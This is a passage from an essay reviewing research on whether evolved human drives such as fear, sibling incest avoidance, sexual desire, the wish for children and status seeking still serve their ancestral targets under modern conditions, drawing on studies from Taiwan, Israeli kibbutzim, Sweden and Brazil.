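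Other experiments measured attention. In *Emotion Drives Attention*, Öhman, Flykt and Esteves (2001) showed people grids of photographs and asked whether one picture differed from the rest. People found a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes. Two later studies found that people spotted modern threats at least as quickly as ancient ones. Blanchette (2006) compared guns and syringes with snakes and spiders, and Fox, Griggs and Mouchlianitis (2007) compared guns with snakes. These results weakened the case that the 2001 finding reflected an alarm system specific to ancient threats.

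Vanessa LoBue's work shows that young children find snakes quickly whether or not they have any experience of them. LoBue (2010) found that they also pick out syringes quickly but not knives, while adults are quick at both. Most young children have had injections, but their parents keep them away from knives. Attention to danger thus seems to be partly inborn and partly learned, and the learned part can catch up within a few years.

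Fear may not match modern risks. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, roughly ten times as many as snakes do. In the United States, road accidents kill around 40,000 people a year and snakes kill about five, yet many Americans are afraid of snakes and few are afraid of getting into a car. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people spend far more time in cars than near snakes, and a snake may be more dangerous per encounter. In parts of rural India, fear of snakes still helps protect people from snakebites.

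Drivers can learn the wrong lesson from experience. The United States has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. At one death per 100 million miles, someone who makes a thousand ten-mile trips a year for 60 years has about a 0.6% chance of causing or suffering a fatal crash. The other 99.4% make all 60,000 trips without one, and each safe arrival makes the next trip feel safer.

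When fear of a modern danger does grow, it may follow what people see and hear more closely than the actual risk. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, news and conversation quickly increased Americans' fear of flying, and many drove instead, which was more dangerous. Gerd Gigerenzer (2004) estimated that about 350 more people than usual died on the roads in the last three months of that year as a result.

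Learned fear generalizes well to modern hazards that hurt immediately or that other people teach vividly, such as hot stoves and guns. It generalizes less well when the harm is rare, delayed or invisible, as learning theory predicts.

### From two weeks to a lifetime

Hall and colleagues found that daily intake fell by about 25 kcal with each day on the ultra-processed diet, compared with 8 kcal on the unprocessed diet. In the second week, people still ate 459 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet. If that gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have vanished about five weeks after the start. If it had leveled off at even a tenth of its original size, people could still have gained weight for years. A two-week trial is too short to show which would have happened.

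Projections from the British trial have the same problem. *Less processed diet may be more beneficial for weight loss* quotes an estimate that men on the minimally processed diet would lose 13% of their weight in a year, roughly the eight-week result multiplied by the number of eight-week periods in a year. But Hall explained to Liebman that people who lose weight burn less energy and grow hungrier, so the loss slows.

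Ward experiments also remove most of what surrounds eating. The participants in 2019 ate alone, paid nothing and couldn't choose between the diets. Outside the ward, the ingredients for a week of the ultra-processed meals cost about $106, compared with $151 for the unprocessed ones. Colleagues also bring doughnuts to the office, which Hall thinks few people did in the 1970s. Excluding cost and company can isolate the effect of the food, but it misses any effect of social reinforcement. *Within-Person Variation in Ultra-Processed Food Consumption* (2026) found that, within individuals, total daily energy intake varied with the amount of ultra-processed food eaten. That is closer to ordinary life, but a party or a hectic day at work could raise both.

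Experiments on fear are even more artificial. A volunteer has agreed to the shocks and knows that they are mild and that a photograph can't hurt them. Sweating palms and quick reactions show that the person has noticed a threat, but not that they would slow down on a wet road. Such experiments can't test some drives at all, because those drives take a whole childhood to develop and researchers can't assign children to families at random.

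## Natural experiments on how people recognize siblings

Adults in Taiwan and Israel raised many unrelated boys and girls together from early childhood, for reasons that had nothing to do with science. Those children's later feelings about one another are some of the best evidence on how people recognize siblings.

Two drives depend on recognizing siblings. People help their siblings, who are likely to carry copies of the same genes. They also avoid sex with them, because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene from both parents. Both drives require an estimate of genetic relatedness, which people can't sense directly.

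A child can't simply rely on what others say about who is family, because their interests may differ from the child's. *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a mother with two sons by one man and a daughter by another. She is equally related to all three, so selection favors mothers who encourage their children to value one another equally. But each son's relatedness is 0.5 to his brother and only 0.25 to his half-sister, so his genes would spread more if he favored his brother.

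A child cannot learn from experience which cues indicate relatedness. To do so, the child would already have to know who was related to whom, as Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides point out in *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007). On their account, natural selection fixed which cues matter, and each child learns which people show them.

### Newborns and years under one roof

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides proposed two cues that people use to recognize siblings. The stronger one is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, who in ancestral conditions was almost certainly a sibling. Only the older child of a pair can see this, so the younger child has to rely on the second cue, the number of years the two live together while growing up.

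To test this, they surveyed over 600 people. Participants reported how many favors they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Others rated how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked sex between an unnamed brother and sister among 19 wrongs that included murder and speeding. The table shows the correlation between each answer and years of living together, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

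| Response | Newborn cue absent | Newborn cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Sexual disgust (ranking) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Sexual disgust (men's ratings) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Participants who had the newborn cue were generally helpful toward the sibling and averse to incest, however long the two had lived together. Among participants without the cue, both responses increased with time spent living together and took 14 to 18 years to reach the same level. The similar pattern in helping and disgust suggests that both drives rely on a single estimate of relatedness.

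Years spent living with a sibling of the same sex had no relationship to people's views on sibling incest, and years with any sibling did not predict how generous people were in general. These results count against the explanation that stable, traditional families produce children who both live together longer and hold stricter views.

The measure of the newborn cue is less convincing because it partly records a belief. Nobody observed any mothers, and participants counted as having the cue if they had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and were certain that they shared a biological mother. Lieberman and colleagues reply that living together from birth and certainty about the mother predicted helping better in combination than either did alone.

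Sznycer and colleagues repeated the test for helping in six studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, and both cues again predicted helping. Seeing one's father care for the baby made no difference, although it could have helped children tell full siblings from half-siblings.

### Brides who grew up with their husbands

Surveys can't separate the cues from real kinship very well, because most people who grow up together as siblings are biological siblings. But in northern Taiwan, many families used to adopt a girl, often as a baby, and raise her to marry their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf calls this a minor marriage. In a major marriage, the couple usually met for the first time on their wedding day.

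From 1905, Taiwan's Japanese colonial government kept registers of every household's births, adoptions, marriages and divorces. In *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, Wolf summarizes his findings from over 20,000 marriages he reconstructed from these records. When the girl joined her future husband's household at a young age, minor marriages had 40% lower fertility than major ones and were three times as likely to end in divorce. Wolf also asked relatives and neighbors about 551 women. By their account, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have affairs.

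Girls who arrived at a younger age went on to have fewer children. Those who arrived in their first year of life had 185 births per 1,000 years of marriage, compared with 229 for those who arrived at three and about 265 for those who arrived at nine or ten. Fertility differed little for those who arrived when older. In a few families the girl arrived before her future husband was born, and these couples also had few children. Wolf concluded that the effect depends mainly on how old the younger partner is when the two first meet.

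These results support Edward Westermarck's 1891 hypothesis that people who live closely together from early childhood become averse to sex with each other. They also fit the newborn cue, because a boy whose mother nursed an adopted baby saw what he would have seen if the baby had been his biological sister.

Adopted girls may have been unhappy for other reasons. Families often treated them worse than their sons, and neighbors looked down on minor marriages. The effect of age at adoption doesn't rule this out, since girls adopted younger also had more years in which to be mistreated.

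Wolf tested the rival explanations in several ways and concluded that they failed. Some adopted girls ended up marrying someone else, so he could check whether adoption alone led to small families. He also compared households by occupation and land tax, and paired sisters-in-law who had married in different ways. Among girls who had all arrived as babies, the signs of aversion were weaker when the boy was at least eight years older and so less of a playmate. Mistreatment does not easily explain that pattern, although there were few such couples.

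Science News' *Mother and Child Disunion* reports that in the communities Wolf studied, about two-thirds of girls from both especially poor and well-off families had gone to adoptive homes by age 15, so the adopted girls did not come mainly from destitute families.

"Aversion" may still be too strong a word. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, note that minor marriages produced more than four children on average, and object that fertility and divorce are poor measures of desire. Both points are fair, but these couples' families pressed them to have sons, so the number of children probably understates their reluctance. Social reinforcement got them to marry and have children, but apparently didn't make them want each other as much as other couples did.

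### The kibbutz dispute

On Israel's collective farms, the kibbutzim, children used to live from birth in groups of the same age. They slept, ate and washed together, and saw their parents for a few hours in the afternoon. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up this way. Only 14 were between members of the same group, and none of those couples had been together throughout their first six years. Shepher took this as proof of an aversion that forms by the age of six.

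The rarity of marriages between people raised together on Israeli kibbutzim was weaker evidence of sexual aversion than it seemed. Most young people left for military service before marrying and met many other potential partners there. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, cites a reanalysis in which the number of marriages within groups was close to what would be expected given the other partners available.

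Shor and Simchai asked people directly. They interviewed 60 adults from 22 kibbutzim who had spent at least their first six years in a group:

| Feeling toward peers | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Strong attraction to at least one | 33% |
| Moderate attraction to at least one | 20% |
| Indifference | 43% |
| Aversion | 3% (two women) |

Only three people reported consensual intercourse with a peer. Many attributed this to disapproval or to the awkwardness a failed romance would cause in a group nobody could leave. People from kibbutzim asked one woman, "What is this, incest?" when, in her twenties, she dated a former classmate.

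These interviews rule out a strong, automatic aversion to everyone a person grows up with, but not a weaker effect. A single attraction in a whole childhood was enough to count as having been attracted to a peer, and the average interviewee had six peers of the opposite sex. Shor and Simchai did not measure attraction to outsiders for comparison, though some interviewees said they had been more attracted to outsiders. A later survey of 49 kibbutz-raised adults by Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel, which Shor reviews, found that men were less attracted to women they had lived with longer. Women were more attracted to men they had lived with longer, which nobody had predicted.

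Kibbutz children also lacked the stronger cue of seeing their own mothers nurse their peers. This might explain why they felt less aversion to each other than the Taiwanese couples did. But the same people were strongly averse to sex with their real siblings, with whom they had spent far less time than with their peers. Shor attributes this to the incest taboo, but allows that smell or other traces of the mother's care might also have contributed. The kibbutz evidence can't separate these explanations, because the real siblings were both related and subject to the taboo.

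Taiwan is the better test of whether growing up together reduces attraction, because the adults there wanted the couple to have sex. Shor, a critic of Westermarck's hypothesis, concedes that the evidence from Taiwan, and similar evidence from Lebanon, suggests that growing up together may reduce attraction even without a prohibition. Read (2014), in *Incest Taboos and Kinship*, considers the effect unresolved and lists several societies, including the Samaritans and the Chukchee, as evidence against it. A moderate reduction in attraction seems to fit the evidence best.

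### Learning that stops

If this account is right, the drive to avoid mating with siblings depends on learning whom to avoid, mainly in childhood. Someone who comes to like coffee at 20 can go off it at 40, but a Taiwanese bride could live with her husband for decades without losing the aversion to him that she had learned as a child.

Living together is an informative cue to kinship only during childhood, so people who stopped learning from it as adults would make fewer mistakes. Two children who share a home are probably siblings, but two adults who share a home may well be a couple. If adults kept using years of living together as a cue to kinship, husbands and wives would gradually start to see each other as brother and sister.

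Researchers disagree about when the learning ends. Wolf puts most of the effect before the age of three and the rest before ten. Lieberman and colleagues found that total years together up to 18 generally predicted people's responses better than the age at which they began living together. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, asked Chinese students about a fictional brother and sister who become lovers. Men who lacked the newborn cue were more disgusted if they were within three years of their own sister's age. Women and men who had the cue showed no difference. The study modestly supports an early period, since only one group of 75 men showed the effect.

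It is also uncertain how completely the learning stops. Wolf's fertility rates are averages over ages 15 to 45, so a slow recovery late in a marriage would not show up in them. A few people in the kibbutz interviews had become involved with a peer only after the group broke up, and one woman said she had suddenly seen the man in a different light.

One hypothesis to test on other drives is that learning helps only with changes that occur before the learning ends. A drive shaped by learning only in childhood can adjust to an unusual upbringing, but it should misfire if adult life no longer matches what the person learned as a child. The frogs in the pond face a different obstacle, because they can learn as adults but never see what happens to their eggs.

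### What knowing changes

The other lesson to test is that a learned response may persist even after people know the truth. The Taiwanese couples knew by their wedding that they were not siblings, and they still had fewer children and more divorces. According to Shor, though, Read objects that the couples grew up as brother and sister and learned otherwise only around the time of the marriage. If so, they may still have been affected by a taboo they absorbed as children. Learning the truth still didn't remove their reluctance, but that reluctance could have come from their earlier belief as well as from living together.

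Stepsiblings and adopted siblings provide a cleaner test, because participants in the American survey knew these siblings weren't blood relatives. Years of living together still predicted helping (a correlation of 0.38) and men's sexual disgust (0.47). But these figures come from only 22 and 16 pairs, respectively.

In the larger sample of younger siblings, believing that a sibling was a closer relative was associated with more help but not with sexual aversion, once the analysis accounted for years together. The drive to help siblings therefore seems less closely tied to perceptual cues than the drive to avoid sex with them, even though both may use the same estimate of relatedness.

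### How often modern families mislead the drive

Among older siblings in the survey by Lieberman and colleagues, 84% had the newborn cue. In the other 16% of pairs, most of the younger children were stepsiblings or half-siblings through the father, and the average relatedness was only 0.14, so a weaker response was usually appropriate. One sample of mostly young Americans can't represent every modern country, but it suggests that the old cues still work in most homes. Day care also brings unrelated children together, but for much less time than a kibbutz did, and aversion was rare even in the kibbutz.

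In some families, the cues do not match actual kinship. Unrelated children who grow up as siblings may feel no attraction to each other, which does little harm because they have many other potential partners. They may also help each other as if they were related, which most adoptive parents would welcome. The more dangerous error occurs when siblings grow up apart. The children of the Dutch sperm donor mentioned earlier may have hundreds of half-siblings. If two of them met as adults, neither cue would be present, and they would have to rely on records or a DNA test to learn that they were related.

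The drive to avoid sex with siblings still works for most people under modern conditions. Its target is abstract, it depends on a few inherited cues, and adults can do little to retrain it. It works because most mothers still care for their own babies at home, where the older children can see them.

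## Population records on sex, children and status

Sexual desire has generalized less well to modern conditions than the drive to avoid sex with siblings, because contraception lets people have sex without conceiving. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes*, which reviews whether masculine men have more children, notes that researchers in industrialized countries often count sexual partners instead of offspring, since contraception has weakened the link between the two.

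The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world's fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. This rate is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates lasted throughout her life. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that more than half of all countries and areas are below 2.1, roughly the rate a rich country needs to replace its population. The United Nations counts nearly a fifth below 1.4, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports that the American rate has reached a record low of 1.6.

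Global fertility may already have fallen below replacement. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) describes a paper by the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who put the global replacement rate closer to 2.2 children per woman because more children die in poor countries. They think fertility probably fell below that rate this year. The United Nations expects this to happen two decades from now.

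Modern contraceptives made it easier to have sex without having children, but people had managed it before. French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, when the main method was withdrawal. By the target yardstick, sexual desire misfires both when a jewel beetle tries to mate with a bottle and when a couple uses a condom. The beetle has mistaken the bottle for a mate, whereas the couple's misfire is possible because they know what a condom prevents, and they usually welcome the result.

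Sexual desire still leads to many unplanned conceptions: the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) estimated in 2022 that nearly half of the world's pregnancies are unintended. The link between desire and conception persists where people lack contraception or use it unreliably, but is mostly broken elsewhere.

### The wish for children

Contraceptives and abortion have been available in Sweden with few restrictions since the mid-1960s. If people had children only because they wanted sex, reliable contraception should have nearly ended childbearing there. Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, used registers covering the Swedish-born population born from 1940 to 1970, apart from people who emigrated or died early. Women had their children later over time, but they still ended up with about two on average. Many of those parents must have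 stopped using contraception on purpose.

Fertility treatment is even clearer evidence that people want children for reasons other than sex. In vitro fertilization involves weeks of injections, often costs thousands of dollars and fails more often than it works, yet more than ten million children have been born through it. Adoptive parents also go through long assessments to raise a child who carries none of their genes, so they can't just want genetic descendants. But many of them adopt only after failing to conceive, which suggests that they would have preferred a biological child.

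Surveys find that people generally want more children than they have. European surveys since about 1980 have found a steady preference for two children, even in countries where the birth rate is well below that. In a 14-country survey that UNFPA reported in 2025, about one in five adults expected not to have the number of children they wanted, usually because they expected fewer. According to Eastern Mirror's (2025) summary of the report, UNFPA considers the real crisis to be people's inability to choose the size of their families freely. But people can name an ideal family size without having to act on it, and some probably repeat what they think is normal.

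While sex reliably led to babies, sexual desire and affection for the babies who arrived would have been enough, so it isn't obvious why evolution would have produced a separate wish for children. Caroline Foster argued in 2000 that humans evolved a disposition to nurture rather than to have children, and that people who understand where babies come from turn this disposition into a conscious wish for at least one child. This would explain why so many people are satisfied with one or two children, since even one gives a parent plenty to nurture. The wish would also depend on knowing about conception, whereas sexual desire doesn't.

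Falling birth rates understate how well the wish for children, whatever its origin, has generalized to modern conditions. The target of that wish is raising children who survive, and birth rates don't measure survival. In the hunter-gatherer and historical populations that Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson compiled in 2013, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, so a mother of five could expect to raise two or three. The human population also barely grew for most of prehistory, so the average woman can't have had many more than two children who lived to become parents. A Swedish woman with two healthy children matches that. She could have raised far more with her resources, which counts against the drive under the reproduction yardstick but not under the target yardstick.

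Some people who want children do not end up having them. A woman who puts off parenthood until 40 may find that she can no longer conceive, and she would have felt no sign of this at 30.

### What status did for men's families

Selection could have favored a desire for status only if status helped people leave descendants. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 288 results from 46 studies. They left out industrial societies to limit the effects of contraception and modern medicine. Their measures of status were physical strength or size, hunting skill, wealth and political influence. The average correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the differences in men's reproductive success. A small advantage can still affect evolution if it persists for many generations.

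The benefit depended on the marriage system. In this table, a positive figure means that higher-status men did better.

| Outcome | Societies with polygyny | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success, such as number of wives | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Survival of the man's children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's age, health or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

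Status thus seems to have helped men mainly by giving them more children, and only slightly by keeping those children alive. Among other primates, the link between male rank and mating success was much stronger, at 0.80 on a scale that stretches large correlations, or about 0.66 as an ordinary correlation.

The link between men's status and their reproductive success didn't differ significantly by how they earned that status. Strong men, good hunters, rich men and political leaders all had somewhat more reproductive success. The link was about as strong among foragers (0.18) as among farmers (0.18), and higher among herders (0.29), though the herder figure comes from only 15 results. A boy couldn't inherit the knowledge of whether his neighbors would admire hunters or landowners, so these results suggest why selection might favor wanting regard however it could be earned. They don't establish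 what men want when they seek status, because Byrnes's Approval Reward would have led them to pursue the same things.

These are correlations, so the causation may sometimes run the other way. A man with many grown children has many allies, which could raise his political influence. Good health could also make a man a better hunter and more fertile. The analysis covers men only, and von Rueden and Jaeggi describe the causes of women's status as an open area of research.

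Social norms may also limit how many children status can bring. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* compared 90 human populations and found that inequality in how many children people had varied little among foragers, herders and farmers. If wealth alone decided who had children, inequality should have been greater where a few men could own most of the land or cattle. The study suggests that rules favoring monogamy limited this inequality.

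### Income and children in rich countries

Kolk added up each Swede's income from age 20 and compared it with the number of children they had. Men in the lowest income groups had fewer than 1.5 children on average by age 50, while those in higher groups had well over 2. The average number of children kept rising up to very high incomes. This pattern appeared in every generation Kolk studied.

Among women born in 1940, those with low incomes had the most children. By the 1960 birth cohort, women with the lowest incomes had the fewest, and those somewhat above the middle of the income range had the most.

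Part of the reversal comes from how Kolk measured income. Disposable income includes child allowances, which Sweden normally pays to the mother, and parental leave benefits, so having a child adds to it directly. The link was weaker for women's earnings from work, which exclude both. Still, women born in 1970 who had two children by 42 had earned more at work than childless women of the same age, despite averaging more than two years away from their jobs.

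Children can also lower a woman's income. *Gendered Relationship of Childbearing with Earnings Accumulated by Midlife* found that women born in 1974–75 had earned 29% less than men by age 44 in Sweden and 32% less in Finland, and that childbearing strongly affected the gap in Finland. So the Swedish records combine at least two effects, because income affects whether people have children and having children affects income. Kolk says his design can't separate them. Men with poor prospects may also have more trouble finding a partner, which would fit the high rate of childlessness among poor men.

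Sweden has unusually cheap day care and generous parental leave. In most rich countries during the twentieth century, people with higher incomes had fewer children. The Institute for Family Studies' *A changing relationship* points out that the best-educated American women still typically have the fewest. In N-IUSSP's *Income and fertility*, Kolk speculates that the positive link between income and number of children will spread to more countries this century, and cites consistent findings from the United States, Finland and regions of Europe.

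Income is also a rough measure of status, since a plumber may earn more than a professor but get less deference. And Kolk compares richer and poorer people in the same country, which can't refute Hanson's idea that growing wealth has made nearly everyone put too much effort into status. Swedish men could all be putting too much effort into their careers even though the highest earners had the most children.

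We can't tell from population records whether the drive for status generalized to modern conditions, because its target is regard rather than children. The records do show that higher regard doesn't always go with having more children. Swedish men with higher status still tend to have more children, at least if income is a fair measure of status. For women, the link has depended on whether they could keep a career after giving birth.

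### Likes as rewards

Giving a like on social media takes one tap, so people can receive a sign of approval without much regard behind it. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether likes affect people's behavior the way food affects an animal's. They analyzed 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

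Their model adapts a theory of how fast a rat presses a lever. Pressing quickly takes effort, but waiting delays the next reward. If τ is the wait between actions, C the cost of hurrying and R the average rate of reward, the total cost in the simplest version is

C/τ + Rτ,

which is lowest when τ = √(C/R). If rewards become four times as frequent, the animal should wait half as long. In the model of posting, an action is a post and the reward is its likes. The model also learns R from experience, so a run of popular posts should make the next ones come sooner.

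For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model fitted the timing of posts better than one in which likes had no effect. Users waited about 18%, or eight hours, less between posts when their estimated rate of reward was high than when it was low. On the three forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%. In a simpler test that did not depend on the model, past likes also helped predict when people posted next.

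People may post more often on a good holiday and also get more likes for their holiday pictures, so Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment. They had 176 people share memes for 25 minutes on an imitation social network, where each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes, a modest effect that holidays can't explain.

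The likes supposedly came from other participants, but the researchers set their number. As with the mice that licked at blue light, the cue had its effect without the thing it normally indicates. The experiment didn't test how people respond when they learn the likes are fake, so it doesn't distinguish wanting people's regard from wanting the likes themselves.

Some users may keep posting to some extent even when the likes stop. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, studied 2,696 Twitter users and found that a mixture of reward learning and habit fitted their posting better than the model of Lindström and colleagues. Habit here means posting at one's recent pace regardless of likes, and it had more weight among the most frequent posters. Younger people and women adjusted their posting more in response to likes than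 older people and men.

Turner and colleagues suggest that likes exploit an evolved preference for rewards that take little effort, but they found no link between how people learned from likes and their wellbeing. Likes from friends probably still reflect some regard. The drive for status seems most likely to misfire when people collect large numbers of likes from strangers who soon forget the post.

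### Soap operas in Brazil

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, though the government had no policy to lower it. For part of that time, advertising contraceptives was illegal. Meanwhile, the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%, and much of the country watched the evening soap operas on the network Globo. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea examined 115 of these series in *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2008). Among the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one.

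Globo's signal reached different places in different years, partly because governments granted broadcasting licenses as political favors. This let La Ferrara and colleagues compare births in an area before and after the signal arrived. Globo coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, or about 6% of the average chance, which is about the same effect as two extra years of schooling. The reduction was 8% among women aged 25 to 34 and 11% among those aged 35 to 44, with no clear effect below 25. Women apparently had the children they wanted and then stopped earlier.

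Fertility didn't decline before the year Globo's television signal arrived, and neither a future signal nor a signal in a neighboring area predicted a decline. This is evidence against the possibility that television simply reached places where births were already falling. Parents with Globo coverage were also more likely to name babies after characters in that year's series. The drop in births was larger after series about people rising in society, and among women close in age to the heroines.

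A rival network, SBT, showed imported programs that Brazilians didn't see as realistic, and its arrival had no significant effect on births. La Ferrara and colleagues take this as a sign that the stories on Globo affected births, not just having something to do in the evening. This comparison is weaker than the others because SBT started only in 1981 and many of its viewers probably had Globo already.

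Soap operas explain only a small part of the national decline. Six percent of 5.8 children is about 0.35, roughly an eighth of the fall between 1970 and 1991. The effect of soap operas is also only an indirect test of social reinforcement, because a fictional heroine can't approve or disapprove of her viewers. Viewers may have copied her, or learned from her that small families were possible. Social approval would play a part later if neighbors who watched the same series stopped asking a mother of two when she would have her third.

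### Whose approval matters

Some religious communities openly honor parents of large families. In Israel, ultra-Orthodox Jewish women have more than six children on average and secular Jewish women about two, though the two groups use the same hospitals and share much of their ancestry. Married women among the Hutterites, Protestants who farm communally in North America, averaged about ten children around 1950. The Hutterite birth rate has since fallen by roughly half, much too quickly for genetic change to explain.

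Approval is only one of the differences between these groups and their neighbors. A Hutterite colony shares the cost of raising children, so a tenth child adds little to the parents' own expenses. People who want a different life can also leave, which leaves those who like large families.

A change within one country is more informative. In late 2007 the head of the Georgian Orthodox Church, Ilia II, promised to personally baptize every third or later child of married Orthodox couples. The offer brought honor but no money, and births rose over the next two years. The economy and the quality of birth records were also changing, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

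Religious approval can also discourage having children. The Shakers, an American sect that peaked at several thousand members in the nineteenth century, admired celibacy. They had to rely on converts and orphans for new members, and only a handful of Shakers are left.

Approval therefore moves behavior toward whatever the group admires, which secures a drive's original target only if the two go together. The anthropologist William Irons, whom von Rueden and Jaeggi quote, thought that in most societies people count as successful for doing things that make having descendants likely. A respected surgeon can feed a family, as a respected hunter could, but she spends many of her most fertile years in training.

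The source of social approval may also matter. Lesley Newson and colleagues proposed in 2005 that birth rates fall when people start spending more time with non-relatives. Parents gain genetically from grandchildren and tend to encourage their children to have them, while friends and colleagues have no such stake. In a later role-playing experiment, women gave advice more favorable to having children when they played a mother than when they played a friend. This was only role play, but the idea explains how social reinforcement could have supported the wish for children in a village and weakened it in a city, without any change in how much people care about approval.

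Small families could have spread further because people admired the successful and copied them. Kolk notes that high-status Europeans were the first to have fewer children, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and that others followed. He suggests that the preferences behind small families have now reached every class in Sweden, so income now determines who can afford another child. This would explain why richer people first had fewer children than poorer people and later had more. It is hard to test this explanation against the simpler one that day care and parental leave made it easier for women to combine children with well-paid work.

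### Wanting fewer children or being unable to afford them

A birth rate can't show how many children people want. If women in one country want three children but stop at two because housing is expensive, and women in another want one but have a second by accident, both countries have a rate of two births per woman. Income, schooling and the cost of children have changed together over the past century, and each could lower births without changing how many children people want. More schooling, for example, delays marriage, raises the pay a mother gives up and makes contraception easier to use.

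Sudden changes in the cost of having children help to distinguish how many children people want from how many they can afford. Kolk cites studies from Quebec and Israel in which higher child benefits led to more births, and evidence that births in rich countries tend to rise and fall with the economy. A new benefit is unlikely to make people fonder of children within a year or two, so some people must have already wanted a child they thought they couldn't afford.

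To find out whether approval changes what people want, researchers have to ask people what they prefer as well as count births. The Brazilian census did not ask about preferences, but Robert Jensen and Emily Oster used a survey that did. It covered 180 Indian villages, 21 of which got cable television between 2001 and 2003. After cable arrived, women in those 21 villages had fewer births and became less likely to say they wanted their next child to be a son. The cost of children does not easily explain the change in preference, which appeared within a year or two of the first broadcasts.

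## Scoring the drives side by side

The 2026 scores by dynomight appear to be the only explicit attempt to rate how well human drives generalized. They cover seven goals that probably helped our ancestors leave descendants. A score of ten means that people pursue the goal as strongly as ever.

| Goal | Score | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Status and esteem | 10 | People seem as interested as ever |
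| Immediate bodily needs | 9.5 | Most people don't eat very well |
| Self-protection | 9 | Most people could do more to avoid traffic accidents |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Technology offers substitutes, and other activities compete |
| Keeping a mate | 8, with a question mark | Divorce has declined since the 1980s, but the comparison with tribal bands is unclear |
| Parenting | 7 | People go to great lengths to have children, but fertility is falling |
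| Friends and family | 6 | Most adults could make more friends but don't |

These made-up numbers average 8.2. dynomight expects other people's to differ, but thinks the conclusion that people still pursue these goals is fairly safe.

A scorer could get a high average by choosing goals that match what people do now. dynomight calls this painting the target around the arrow, and tries to avoid it by counting only lasting goals that were strongly related to reproduction in ancestral conditions. The list comes from *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (2010), in which Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues revised Abraham Maslow's pyramid by asking what recurring problem each motive solved. For example, they removed self-actualization because people who develop their talents tend to gain esteem and mates, so it didn't seem to be a separate motive.

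This precaution helps, but psychologists draw up such lists by studying living people. A drive that modern conditions had extinguished would probably be missing from them, so the average may be too high.

dynomight also considers high scores more informative than low ones. If people still pursue a goal, evolution was evidently able to instill it, whereas a low score may only mean that the goal never mattered much to selection. That is reasonable if the question is what evolution can achieve. To learn which features make a drive fail, though, we need real failures to compare with the successes.

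### Eight drives and four features

The next table shows how eight drives score on the target yardstick rather than on pursuit. A question mark means another careful scorer could easily disagree with the score.

| Drive | Abstractness of target | Lifetime learning | Social reinforcement | Tie to perception | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | Low | Low | Low | High | Held up |
| Appetite for sweet and fatty food | Medium? | Low? | Medium | High | Misfires |
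| Fear of snakes | Low | Medium? | Low | High | Held up |
| Aversion to siblings as mates | High | Medium | High? | High | Held up |
| Sexual desire | High? | Medium? | Medium | High | Misfires |
| Wish for children | Medium | High? | High | Low | Held up? |
| Care of one's children | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Held up |
| Status seeking | High | High | High | Low? | Held up? |

Sexual desire counts as having an abstract target because nobody can perceive conception when it happens, although a pregnancy shows within months. Aversion to siblings gets a medium score for learning because it mostly stops being learned after childhood. Its score for social reinforcement is doubtful because researchers can't easily separate the aversion from the taboo. Status seeking gets a low score for its tie to perception because the markers of status vary so much, but the score should be higher if Byrnes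 is right that the underlying reward is felt approval.

Care of one's children means feeding, comforting and protecting a child who already exists. An infant's cry triggers it, but parents also worry about a teenager who is out of sight. In rich countries, about one child in a hundred now dies before adulthood. Clean water, vaccines and better food are the main reasons the rate is so low, but small children depend on their parents to provide them.

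Both drives that misfired are tightly tied to perception, but so are three of the drives that held up, so a tight tie does not guarantee a misfire. The abstractness of a drive's target doesn't separate the two groups either, since two of the three drives with highly abstract targets held up. Drives shaped by lifetime learning seem slightly more likely to hold up.

The four drives that scored high on social reinforcement all generalized to modern conditions, as did the two that scored low, and only the two in the middle misfired. The result for the high scorers is the neatest for any feature, but it is hard to see why a moderate amount of approval would be worse than none.

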